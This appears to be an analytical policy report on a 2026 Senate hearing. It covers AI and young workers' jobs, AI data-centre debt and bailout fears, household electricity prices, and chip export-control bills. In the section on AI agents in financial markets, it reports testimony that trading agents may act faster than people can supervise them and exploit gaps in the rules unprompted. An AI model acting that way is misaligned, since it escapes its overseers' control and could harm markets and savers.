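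*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) describes its results as descriptive and reports that the gap shrinks after accounting for education. That change is hard to interpret, since AI may affect graduates' jobs precisely because those jobs use knowledge learned from books. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys.

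Rinehart preferred another explanation, that AI makes hiring harder rather than doing the work of the people who would have been hired. Applicants can use ChatGPT to send out many more applications, and employers can advertise more jobs that they are not seriously trying to fill. Each side then finds it harder to tell who is interested. Experienced people can rely on references, portfolios and contacts, but beginners have little to distinguish them from hundreds of other applicants.

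Rinehart's theory fits the difference between age groups and is consistent with employers' complaints about floods of applications. It explains the difference between occupations less well, since beginners also apply online for jobs where AI mostly assists people. Rinehart offered it only as a theory and gave no test of it. If he is right, better ways for young applicants to prove their ability would help much more than retraining them for different occupations.

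### The evidence from the second half of 2026

Graduates looking for work in the summer of 2026 were perhaps the first to do so when many employers were using AI heavily, which made them a good test of its effect on jobs. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly survey to follow people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. This group's unemployment always rises in summer, so the researchers compared June, July and August with the same months in the previous four years. They found no spike in unemployment and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees.

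Official unemployment excludes people who want a job but have not recently looked for one. Counting them raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but the rate still did not increase significantly in 2026. SIEPR puts recent graduates' unemployment at 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 points higher than three years before, but the rate had also risen for others. Since 2022, unemployment had grown slightly less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI (0.77 points) than in the least exposed fifth (0.85 points).

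This makes the most alarming predictions hard to defend for 2026, but it does not contradict the payroll data. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop is employed, and would count as evidence of harm only in a study that tracked workers' occupations.

The clearest sign of an effect from current AI systems came in November. Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, combined records of AI use with 34.8 million American job advertisements from publicly traded companies. He measured each company's exposure by how its share price moved in weeks when the use of AI agents changed. Companies one standard deviation more exposed than average, a fairly typical difference, had 2.11% lower growth in advertisements over the next six months and 3.20% lower over nine.

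Tsyvinski also found that after the release of Claude Code 2.0, an Anthropic product that made agents much more capable, the same difference in exposure predicted 4.73% lower growth in job advertisements over six months. The slower growth was concentrated in jobs below senior level. General use of AI had no significant relationship with job advertisements once he accounted for agents, which could explain why studies of chatbots found so little effect.

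Share prices are an indirect measure, though, because they reflect what investors believe agents will do to a company and may also move with other news about the same industries. Job advertisements are an imperfect measure of employment too, especially if Rinehart is right that employers post more openings that they don't intend to fill. The figures also compare companies with each other, so they don't measure how many jobs were lost nationally. SIEPR cites evidence from July that advertisements for software developers, whose work is among the most exposed, had grown faster over the previous year than those for other occupations.

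### Pay and the value of work

Myers West's claim that AI devalues work is partly about pay, and the evidence on pay is mostly against her so far. Earnings did not change in Denmark, wages rose at the firms in the European Investment Bank study, and the Stanford researchers found an effect on employment but not on base pay. But base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, and a company that hires fewer beginners will pay more on average even if nobody gets a rise.

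She also meant that employers use AI to watch and control people more closely, which may not show in their wages. Rinehart's testimony has little on this, though he agreed that people experience economic change through job security and bargaining power as well as income.

His main reply to fears about inequality was that workers can receive a smaller share of the economy and still be better off. Suppose the economy produces 100 and workers receive 60. If AI raised output to 130 and their share fell from 60% to 50%, they would receive 65. But this requires a very large gain in output. If output rose by only 4%, the productivity increase that European Investment Bank researchers found, workers would be worse off if their share fell below about 58%. Myers West cited an estimate from Bridgewater, an investment firm, that a material part of AI's contribution to growth would go to the profits of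 Nvidia and other chipmakers.

### The 55,000 layoffs

Myers West told senators that 55,000 layoffs in 2025 were attributed to AI, or about 5% of the year's job losses. The number comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps dismissed employees find work and counts the job cuts that employers announce. The 5% is therefore a share of announced cuts, which totaled roughly 1.1 million to 1.2 million. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts more than 1.5 million layoffs and discharges in a typical month, so 55,000 would be about 0.3% of a year's total.

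Employers choose which reason to give for layoffs, and they have motives for choosing AI. A chief executive who blames AI sounds modern and avoids having to answer for falling sales or careless hiring in 2021. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, suspected in a report quoted by Fortune (2026) that some companies were presenting layoffs as "a good news story". Companies may also cut staff to free money for AI investment, in which case AI is a cause of the layoffs but has not taken over anyone's work. Myers West herself told the committee that companies have an incentive to credit AI, which is a good reason to distrust the number she gave.

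Employers blamed AI for layoffs more often in 2026. SIEPR's references include a June report that AI had become the most cited reason for job cuts. That may reflect better AI, a more fashionable excuse or both. But layoff announcements can also understate AI's effect, because they omit the people companies never hire. Human resources executives told researchers that AI's influence was more visible in combined roles and unfilled vacancies than in dismissals. If the Stanford researchers are right about hiring, even an accurate count of layoffs caused by AI would miss most of its effect on jobs.

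### Training, taxes and better statistics

Scott wanted workers to have training but proposed no programme or budget. There is some evidence that training helps people who already have jobs. In the management experiment, people who received a short introduction to the AI tool did better than those who got only the tool. Training may do less for people who can't get hired. The Stanford researchers found that young people were losing ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers were gaining in occupations that rely on practice. More classroom education could therefore teach young people more of the textbook knowledge that AI already supplies.

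Apprenticeships, which Warren proposed alongside free education, answer that objection better because apprentices learn by working. But they depend on employers taking on beginners, and employers in exposed occupations are taking on fewer. A subsidy might persuade them to take on more, though some of the money would go to apprentices they would have hired anyway.

Warren gave more detail about her tax in an article for Time two weeks before the hearing. She wanted higher taxes on the wealthy and on corporations, and a new tax on the energy that data centres use, with larger centres paying more, according to her office's *Warren for TIME* (2026). She argued that the public had a claim on the proceeds because AI companies had trained their models on human creativity and benefited from federal research, the Miami Herald reported. Days later, Senator Bernie Sanders made a similar argument for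 sharing AI's proceeds with the public, according to Fortune (2026).

Electricity use is easy to meter, which makes such a tax practical, but it is a poor measure of harm to workers. A data centre uses the same power whether its chips are replacing clerks or helping to design a drug. Warren did not name a rate. At one cent per kilowatt-hour, a tax on 200 terawatt-hours a year would raise $2 billion, far too little for free college education. Ten cents would raise $20 billion if nobody used less, but it would roughly double the power price for many industrial customers and encourage companies to build abroad. That would undermine the lead in computing power that Warren's export bills are meant to protect. Broadband Breakfast's *Elizabeth Warren* (2026) adds that data-centre companies already pay substantial sales and property taxes. Most of the money for her plans would probably have to come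 from her broader taxes on wealth and profits, which do not depend on AI.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also accepted the idea of taxing AI companies. In an essay that PBS described in June, he proposed incentives for employers to keep workers, and a universal basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. Taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could pay for it. The incentives would share the weakness of an apprenticeship subsidy. A basic income of $1,000 a month for every American adult would cost more than $3 trillion a year, so it makes sense only if AI has also made the country much richer.

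Rinehart's own proposals were cheaper. He recommended improving statistics by linking university records, state workforce data and job advertisements to trace how ideas and workers move into companies. This would be useful in the disagreement over young workers, where the best evidence comes from one payroll company's customers. Linking individuals' records raises privacy questions that he did not discuss. Better data alone would not settle what AI caused, because companies that adopt it differ from those that don't.

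Rinehart wanted Congress to plan for several possible futures, including one in which AI spreads slowly and mostly helps workers and another in which it damages entry-level jobs while making experienced people more productive. Warren's objection to waiting applies here, because a plan doesn't protect workers unless someone is required to carry it out. Congress could address her objection by deciding in advance what would trigger spending on apprenticeships or unemployment support. One possible trigger is the Stanford gap appearing among workers aged 26 to 30, or in the government's own surveys. Rinehart suggested watching for early signs of change but did not say which ones should lead Congress to act.

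## Debt, electricity bills and the risk of a bailout

Warren told the hearing that AI companies were "addicted to debt" and that their failure could cause another crash like the one in 2008. Myers West supplied most of the figures behind this argument, and those on company spending and borrowing are broadly right. It is much harder to predict what would happen if the spending turned out to be a mistake, partly because lenders publish little about who their borrowers are.

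### How companies pay for a data centre

For years the largest technology companies paid for data centres out of their profits. Myers West told senators that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on them in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier. Fortune (2026) gives the same figure for the companies' total capital spending, which includes Amazon's warehouses. The distinction made little difference that quarter, because Amazon's cloud business accounted for $41.5 billion of the company's $45.8 billion in capital spending, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

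Her figure of about $700 billion for the whole year was slightly low. Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that by October the four companies had already spent more than $515 billion and planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the year. Some of the increase buys no extra computing power. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its budget to higher memory chip prices, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

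Profits no longer cover spending on this scale. The four companies' free cash flow, the money left after running the business and paying for investments, fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion the year before. Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion in the third quarter, and it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, according to *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026).

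A company can cover such a gap by selling bonds, which it has to repay with interest regardless of how the data centre performs. In 2026 Amazon sold about $63 billion in bonds, Google's parent Alphabet $45 billion, and Meta and Oracle $25 billion each, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026). Buyers of Amazon's or Alphabet's bonds are relying on income from online shopping and advertising, as well as from AI, for repayment.

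Companies without such businesses often turn to private credit, which is lending by investment funds rather than banks or bond markets. Lenders and borrowers negotiate the terms privately and seldom publish them. Myers West cited a May warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators, that private credit lacks transparency and often goes to weaker borrowers.

A large company can also use a separate legal entity, called a special-purpose vehicle, to own a data centre and borrow for it. Meta owns 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion in total, so its share is $8.2 billion and outside investors supply the other $32.8 billion. Meta will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. The vehicles owe the debt, so it does not appear on Meta's balance sheet.

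Meta still keeps part of the risk. When it announced the Louisiana deal in October 2025, it said the initial lease would run four years, with options to extend. It also promised to pay investors, up to a limit, if it left and the site had lost value. Meta's debt figures include neither commitment.

| Measure | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Market estimate, 2026 to late November | $599 billion | New AI-related debt worldwide |
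| Federal Reserve, by October 2026 | Over $680 billion | Public deals and some privately sold securities |
| Federal Reserve | Over $1 trillion | Leases that have not yet begun |
| Federal Reserve | Over $2 trillion | Guarantees and contract commitments |
| Bank of England | Just over $4 trillion | The largest cloud companies' debt and other commitments |

These figures, from EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), overlap, so they can't be added together. Warren's "upwards of a trillion dollars" is too high for one year's borrowing but too low if it includes leases and other commitments. Alphabet alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, though this isn't the same as debt, because it will receive equipment, computing capacity and energy in return over several years.

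Myers West's comparison exaggerated the growth in borrowing. She compared $121 billion of new debt from big technology companies in 2025 with a forecast of more than $500 billion for 2026, but the forecast covered AI-related debt worldwide. That wider total was $226 billion in 2025, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026). By late November 2026 it had reached $599 billion, which is about 2.7 times the 2025 total, not four or five times.

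She also feared that AI companies would crowd out other borrowers, such as manufacturers. The bond market showed little sign of this. In May the Federal Reserve found that the extra interest companies pay compared with the government was low by historical standards, according to Orrick's *Fed releases its semiannual Financial Stability Report* (2026). Small firms borrowing from local banks may have found it harder to borrow.

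### A chain of circular deals

In a circular deal, a company invests in a customer that then buys its products, either directly or through another company. Myers West's main example was OpenAI. Nvidia had announced that it would invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would install 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. OpenAI had also agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle, which borrows heavily to build data centres and fills them largely with Nvidia chips. Some of Nvidia's investment could therefore return to it as sales.

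Most of the money would still have to come from sources other than Nvidia. Huang had said in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre cost at least $50 billion, of which about $35 billion went to Nvidia. If Nvidia invested $10 billion per gigawatt, it would fund less than a third of its own sales, and OpenAI's customers, shareholders and lenders would have to provide the remaining $40 billion or more. Before Myers West testified, Nvidia had also replaced the $100 billion arrangement with a $30 billion investment in OpenAI, made in early 2026.

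The chain is most fragile at OpenAI. Its contract with Oracle runs for about five years from 2027 and averages $60 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was roughly $13 billion, so it can pay this one supplier only if its sales grow very quickly or investors keep funding it.

If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would still owe its own lenders. It would probably order fewer chips, and Nvidia would lose sales just as its stake in OpenAI lost value. Myers West said that OpenAI owed over a trillion dollars under such deals, but the computing contracts she gave prices for total $610 billion. By November, investors had begun to worry about this chain of deals and were demanding more interest on Oracle's debt.

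### How a loss would reach lenders and households

A small data-centre company could default on its debt if it loses its main tenant, or if it finishes its building late and has to pay interest before it collects any rent. Such delays are common; Myers West cited a Financial Times finding that 40% of the data centres planned for 2026 were behind schedule. If the company defaults, the loss falls on whoever lent to it, perhaps a private-credit fund.

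A private credit fund might lend $10 billion, using $6 billion from pension funds and insurers and $4 billion borrowed from banks. If a fifth of its loans became worthless, it would lose $2 billion. The pension funds and insurers would lose a third of their money, and the banks would lose nothing unless the fund's losses exceeded $6 billion. But the banks might refuse to renew their loans, leaving the fund with less to lend to ordinary businesses. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned in May that a withdrawal of private credit could spread trouble in this way.

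So losses at AI companies could spread through private credit to banks, as Warren described, but they would have to be very large to reach the banks. Before 2008 some investment banks had borrowed about 30 times their own capital, and a fall of a few per cent in their assets was enough to ruin them. Private-credit funds generally borrow much less relative to their capital. The Federal Reserve also found in May that business and household debt was still falling relative to the size of the economy. A bank could still have large hidden exposures, since banks may lend directly to data-centre builders as well as to the funds.

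Pension savers are exposed too. Myers West gave the example of New York's and Pennsylvania's state pension plans, which have invested in a $7 billion Blue Owl fund that helped to finance Meta's Louisiana site. New York's exposure is small, however. Its plan has more than $250 billion, so even if it had supplied the fund's entire $7 billion and lost it all, it would have lost less than 3% of its assets.

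A stock market crash could do more damage. Ma (2026) reported in February, in *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt*, that Federal Reserve staff were more worried about share prices than about technology companies' debts. About 60% of Americans own shares, and seven technology companies make up around a third of the market. Myers West said a crash could destroy over $20 trillion of household wealth, $3 trillion more than the financial crisis did.

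The $20 trillion loss is a scenario, not a forecast. The economist Gita Gopinath published the same figure in The Economist in October 2025 as her estimate of what American households would lose in a fall as severe as the dotcom crash. The comparison with the financial crisis also leaves out how much richer Americans have become. Households lost about a quarter of their wealth in that crisis, while $20 trillion would be roughly a ninth of the more recent total of about $180 trillion.

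Myers West cited Federal Reserve research suggesting that a $1 trillion fall in the stock market would reduce consumer spending by about $35 billion, or 3.5 cents for each dollar lost. She called this a significant shock, but it is less than 0.2% of the roughly $21 trillion Americans spend each year. At the same rate, a $20 trillion fall would reduce spending by $700 billion, or about 3.3%, which would probably cause a recession if it happened within a year.

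The multiplication may not be valid. The ratio is a reasonable guide to an ordinary bad month in the market, but not to a crash. Richer people own most shares and tend to cut their spending less for each dollar they lose, and a fall that reversed quickly might hardly affect their spending. A $20 trillion loss, unlike a $1 trillion one, would also lead companies to dismiss workers and banks to lend less, so people who owned no shares would cut back as well. On the other hand, the Federal Reserve would probably reduce interest rates.

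### Whether the demand is real

Rinehart argued that companies build data centres because customers want computing power, and rejected what he called a folk theory that the centres are a scheme to burn money. People expect an answer within seconds even at the busiest hour, so a provider needs more chips than it uses on average. Some idle capacity is therefore part of the service and not evidence of a bubble.

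Sales so far support his view. Google's cloud revenue rose 63% in the first quarter of 2026, to $20 billion, and Amazon's rose 28%. Alphabet and Microsoft both reported strong cloud growth again in October, according to *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026). Microsoft reduced its spending plan that month, but it attributed the cut to late deliveries of capacity rather than a lack of customers. Since the end of 2024, the large cloud companies have added $365 billion of debt, but their annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have grown by $323 billion.

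That measure overstates earnings, though, because it leaves out the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. Some cloud revenue also comes from AI developers that pay with money from investors, including the cloud companies themselves. Rinehart acknowledged that if businesses are slow to find valuable uses for AI, companies will have built computing power too early. This is a real possibility, because most firms have reported modest productivity gains.

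The Federal Reserve compared the boom with the one in telecoms around 2000, when companies borrowed to lay cables for internet traffic that arrived years later. Many of those companies failed. The crash did not bring down the banking system, but according to a resolution introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), the country did not recover the lost jobs until January 2005. Buying AI chips too early is worse than laying cables too early, because the chips become outdated within a few years.

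Much of the spending on construction goes to imported equipment, so the economy as a whole depends on it less than the total suggests. A crash could still do wide damage. In July, PYMNTS's *US Treasury Report Warns AI Bubble Could Trigger Economic Shockwaves* (2026) reported that a Treasury draft had warned of extensive damage if AI repeated the dotcom bubble, so the concern extended beyond Warren and her fellow Democrats on the committee.

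### Warren's question about a bailout

After her exchange with Feith over the three chip bills, Warren asked Myers West what would happen to families with no money in AI companies. Myers West said they could be hurt through pension funds, layoffs and a possible credit freeze. Warren then asked all four witnesses to say, in a sentence or even a word, whether they would support the Trump administration "bailing out Big Tech CEOs and AI companies".

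Myers West said she would not, and Rinehart answered, "Goodness no." Feith found it hard to generalise and said the Commerce Department could make good use of money left from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. Asked again, he called bringing chip manufacturing home "a better bet". Flynn agreed. He added that he had seen no specific proposal but was "happy to take it back", presumably to ITI's members. Warren accused them of trying to backpedal, according to the Senate Banking Committee transcript.

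Neither Feith nor Flynn endorsed a bailout, and a subsidy for a chip factory is not a bailout. But they did not reject the idea when they had an easy chance to. Flynn had an obvious reason to be cautious, because he represents OpenAI and Microsoft, among other companies.

Warren had introduced the question by saying that OpenAI wanted the administration to help with "de-risking AI expansion" through tax incentives and loan guarantees. In a letter to the White House in October 2025, OpenAI asked it to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and to provide grants, loans and loan guarantees to manufacturers of electrical equipment such as transformers. OpenAI did not ask the government to rescue it if it failed.

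The confusion was partly OpenAI's fault. In November 2025 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that a government "backstop" could help the industry finance its chips. She soon withdrew the word, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. The company did request a 35% credit on investment, which could still be expensive. On a $10 billion investment, the credit would cost taxpayers $3.5 billion even if the project succeeded, whereas a guarantee costs them money only if the borrower defaults.

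Myers West said a bailout had arguably already begun, citing, among other things, federal land for data centres and a $1 billion federal loan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, which will supply Microsoft. "Subsidy" would be a better word than "bailout" for these measures. The loan went to a power company that is supposed to repay it, and it equals about 0.14% of what the four largest companies planned to spend in 2026.

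In October, House Democrats introduced the resolution mentioned above, which opposes any rescue of companies or financial institutions hurt by an AI crash and calls for helping workers and retirees instead. Greg Casar and Maxine Waters led it, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026). The resolution would be nonbinding, so a future Congress could ignore it if a large bank were close to collapse.

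### The AI Bubble Transparency Act

Warren's own bill is meant to show who would lose money. She and Blumenthal announced it on the day of the hearing, although the official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026) dates its introduction to 10 June. The bill would require the Office of Financial Research, within 180 days after it became law, to order financial companies to report their loans to and investments in AI developers, chipmakers, cloud companies and data centres.

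The U.S. Senate text would require lenders to report each loan's borrower, size, interest rate, length and collateral, as well as the borrower's total debts, including those off its balance sheet. If a company refused, the office could compel it to report. The office could exempt financial companies that are small, such as banks with less than $10 billion in assets, or that have less than $500 million at stake in AI.

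Within a year of enactment, the Treasury secretary, who leads a group of regulators called the Financial Stability Oversight Council, would publish a report on how a fall in AI investments could spread. The leaders of the Senate and House banking committees would receive the unredacted data. The bill would not limit any loan. Its timetable is tight, because if the office used its full 180 days before ordering the data, about six months would remain to collect, check and analyse it.

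The bill is a sensible response to the uncertainty over banks because it covers the links between lenders as well as their direct loans to AI companies. The official record shows no action on the bill after its referral to the Banking Committee.

A later bill, the AUDIT AI Act, attracted Republicans. John Kennedy and Mike Rounds joined the Democrats Mark Warner and Angela Alsobrooks in introducing it in November, according to IANS's *US senators seek greater disclosure of AI financing risks* (2026). It would have the Securities and Exchange Commission require public companies to disclose the separate entities, leases and guarantees behind their AI projects. Investors could then see arrangements like Meta's in companies' regular reports. Warren's bill would reveal more about private lenders, but mostly to regulators and a few members of Congress.

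### Household electricity prices

Warren said that residential electricity prices had risen more than 16% since President Trump took office and might rise as much as 40% more by 2030. The federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) put the average price at about 15.9 cents per kilowatt-hour in January 2025 and 18.1 cents that September, an increase of nearly 14%, so a 16% increase by the spring of 2026 is plausible.

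Starting from January also makes the increase look larger. The price per kilowatt-hour is usually lowest that month, because households use a lot of power and spread the fixed charges on their bills over more units. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the price rose only about 7%. The EIA's forecasts implied an average price for 2026 roughly a tenth higher than in 2024. A further 40% rise by 2030, which Warren presented as an upper limit, would mean increases of about 9% a year, well above the recent pace.

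She added that nearly one in three households was struggling to pay utility bills. The EIA found a similar share in 2015, when 31% of households had trouble paying for energy or keeping their homes at a safe temperature. In 2020 the figure was 27%. Much of this hardship therefore predates the AI boom.

Data centres' contribution to the increase varies by place. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that from 2019 to 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster, because utilities could spread the cost of the grid over more sales. Storms, wildfires, gas prices and ageing power lines accounted for much of the national increase.

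Data centres affect bills differently where power stations are scarce. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, pays generators in advance to be available. Its independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of these payments for 2025–26 to data centres. If households paid two-fifths of that, the cost would be about $55 a year for each of the 67 million people PJM serves. Myers West's figure of 267% is less useful for judging a typical bill, because it is the largest five-year rise in wholesale prices near data centres, and wholesale power is only part of the bill.

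Households could also bear some of the losses from an AI crash through their electricity bills. A utility that builds lines and power stations for a data centre recovers the cost over decades, and if the customer disappears, households may have to pay the rest. To address this, Ohio's regulators in 2025 made new large data centres in one utility's area pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Warren complained that the administration had asked companies only for voluntary commitments. A rule like Ohio's would protect households better, whether or not the AI boom lasts.

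### AI agents in financial markets

Rinehart warned of a financial risk unrelated to debt, from the AI agents that banks and funds are beginning to use. These agents can pursue a broad goal and adapt to new information. If many banks and funds build their agents on the same few models, he said, the agents may react to news in the same way at the same time.

Suppose ten funds each hold $10 billion of shares and a large AI company reports poor sales. Ten human managers would probably disagree about the news, and some would buy what others sold. If AI agents ran the funds and all ten decided to sell 5% of their holdings, $5 billion of shares would reach the market with fewer buyers. The price would fall further, which might lead the agents to sell again. Rinehart added that agents can act faster than people can supervise them and may exploit gaps in the rules without anyone telling them to.

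He offered no evidence that this had happened. Agents built on the same model may also behave differently if their owners give them different instructions, data and limits on risk. The basic problem is not new. In August 2007, several funds with similar computer models sold the same shares within days and suffered heavy losses. AI could make such episodes more common if firms that once built their own systems come to rely on the same underlying model.

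American stock exchanges halt trading when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, which gives people time to intervene, but there is no equivalent for corporate bonds or private loans. Regulators do not know how many firms rely on the same models. The AUDIT AI Act would require the SEC to report every year on how automated investment strategies affect prices and on the risk that similar systems will trade the same way at once.

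## What Congress and the administration did after the hearing

Warren had asked Scott to mark up the three chip bills in June, but he apparently never did. The Senate Banking Committee held hearings on affordability and nominations later that month, but it did not hold another on export controls until Huang appeared on 3 December. That day, Politico reported that Scott was signalling support for the bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). A committee vote would have required him to take a position much earlier. By December, the bills' sponsors were trying to pass them through the yearly defence bill instead.

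### The chip bills and the defence bill

The House had moved faster than the Senate. It passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. Its Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export controls in the House, approved the AI Overwatch Act that month, the Chip Security Act in March, and the MATCH Act and the bill against distillation in April. The Senate Banking Committee was therefore the main obstacle to these bills when Warren questioned Feith in June.

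On 17 June, 22 policy specialists asked the leaders of both chambers to put five measures into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2027. Feith and McGuire signed the letter, FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026). So did people from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards. The five measures are the six on Feith's list except for the Chip EQUIP Act, which covers equipment in subsidised factories.

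The signatories wanted Congress to review chip exports as it reviews foreign military sales. Under that process, Congress can pass a resolution against a large arms sale, but the president can veto it, and Congress has never stopped a sale this way. In 2019 it voted against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him.

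Banks also sits on the Armed Services Committee, which writes the Senate's version of the defence bill. On 14 July he announced in a release carried by Targeted News Service that the bill would include the AI Overwatch Act. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act were set to be included too. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy, told Washington to respect market rules and warned against "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. The appeal to market rules was not very convincing, because Beijing had itself been discouraging Chinese companies from buying some of Nvidia's chips.

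The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July, authorising about $1.15 trillion, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared that bill with the Senate committee's version. Leaders of the two chambers then had to negotiate a single text and settle unrelated disputes, since the House had added the SAVE America Act, a measure on voter eligibility.

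Provisions in an early draft of the defence bill could still be dropped before it became law. In 2025 Banks had tried to add the GAIN AI Act to that year's bill, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Nvidia lobbied against the measure with White House support, and negotiators dropped it. Opponents hoped for the same result in 2026. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), published on 17 November, called for a defence bill that would protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry.

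This time, House and Senate leaders agreed to include all three bills. Scott, the last lawmaker who had to approve, did so on 3 December, shortly before the hearing with Huang. Faisal, citing a Bloomberg report, wrote that the leaders could release the full text within days.

| Bill | Purpose | Among the five requests of 17 June | Position on 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Limit sales of advanced chips to China | Yes | Agreed for the defence bill |
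| Chip Security Act | Detect smuggled chips | Yes | Agreed for the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Restrict chipmaking equipment | Yes | Agreed, with a softer rule on servicing |
| Remote Access Security Act | Control chip rental | Yes | Similar language added to the AI Overwatch Act |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Punish unauthorised distillation | Yes | Not one of the three agreed bills |
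| Chip EQUIP Act | Keep Chinese equipment out of subsidised factories | No | Not one of the three agreed bills |

### What the negotiators changed

The negotiated AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, a shorter minimum than in the Senate bill as introduced. If the defence bill became law in late December 2026, the minimum period would end in June 2028, about seven months before President Trump leaves office. His administration could then try to allow sales of Blackwells, which would by then be at least a generation behind Nvidia's best chips, as the H200 was when he approved its sale.

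Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. This provision appears closer to Mast's version than to the original Senate bill. If it also required a joint resolution to block a licence, the president could veto that resolution, as he can with arms sales.

The Chip Security Act had changed more. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March gives Commerce a year instead of six months and lets it choose among several methods of checking where chips are. One method is "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's premises. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, argues that inspections should instead be random or at very short notice, because a buyer who knows the date can prepare.

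Her objection is sound, because a law that exporters could satisfy with scheduled audits would require the kind of check that the alleged Super Micro smugglers had already evaded with dummy servers. The version for the defence bill reportedly still offers a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring, so its effect would depend largely on what Commerce required.

The bills are weaker than Warren's description of them on 3 December. She said the package would ban sending chips or chipmaking equipment to China and require a tag on every chip that leaves the United States. Under the bills, BIS could still license H200s, toolmakers could ask for permission to service restricted machines, and an exporter might not have to tag anything.

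Nvidia had meanwhile begun to require some tracking itself. On 30 November it said that neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for audits by the American government. Flynn's objection to a tracking mandate is harder to sustain now that the largest supplier has chosen to require tracking. But new management at Nvidia could change the requirement, which does not cover every kind of buyer.

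Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 lapses. The distillation bill and the similar BLADE Act could lapse unless negotiators had included them elsewhere in the defence bill, which both chambers still had to vote on and Trump had to sign. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. When Trump vetoed the 2020 bill over other matters, Congress overrode him.

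### The November rule

On 15 November, BIS released the rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, the administration's largest change since the hearing. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal around Huang, who had resigned three days earlier. The scandal may explain the timing, but officials must have started writing such a detailed rule well before. Morrison Foerster notes that exporters had generally expected some of the changes.

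BIS also used the rule to repeal most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had announced 18 months earlier that it would not enforce. This restored older licence requirements for chips going to China and several other groups of countries. Exporters no longer have to guess which parts of an abandoned rule still apply, the problem that led to the 31 May notice. The repeal also removed the licence requirement for exporting the parameters of the most powerful closed models. This changed little, because BIS had not been enforcing the requirement and developers of closed models rarely hand over their parameters.

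The new rule gives foreign server makers less leeway because it has no exemption for products with only a small share of American parts. It applies to any server containing a covered chip, wherever the server is built, if the seller knows it will go to a data centre serving Chinese companies above the limit. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, expected the rule to bring much closer scrutiny of sales to foreign data centres.

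Because this is an interim final rule, it took effect before the public could comment. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to send objections, which would leave BIS about four weeks to answer them before the February deadline for existing data centres. Morrison Foerster expects companies to argue about the limit and how BIS adds together linked data centres.

If the defence bill's language on remote access becomes law, the policy would be harder for a later administration to reverse. Until then, BIS can change the rule much as it changed its policy on H20s and H200s.

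### The talks between Trump and Xi

Trump had agreed with President Xi Jinping to hold formal talks on AI after visiting Beijing in May. According to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), Treasury Secretary Bessent said in June that China was willing to talk only "because we are ahead", and concluded that America had to stay ahead. On that view export controls help diplomacy, though Beijing could equally respond to them by conceding less.

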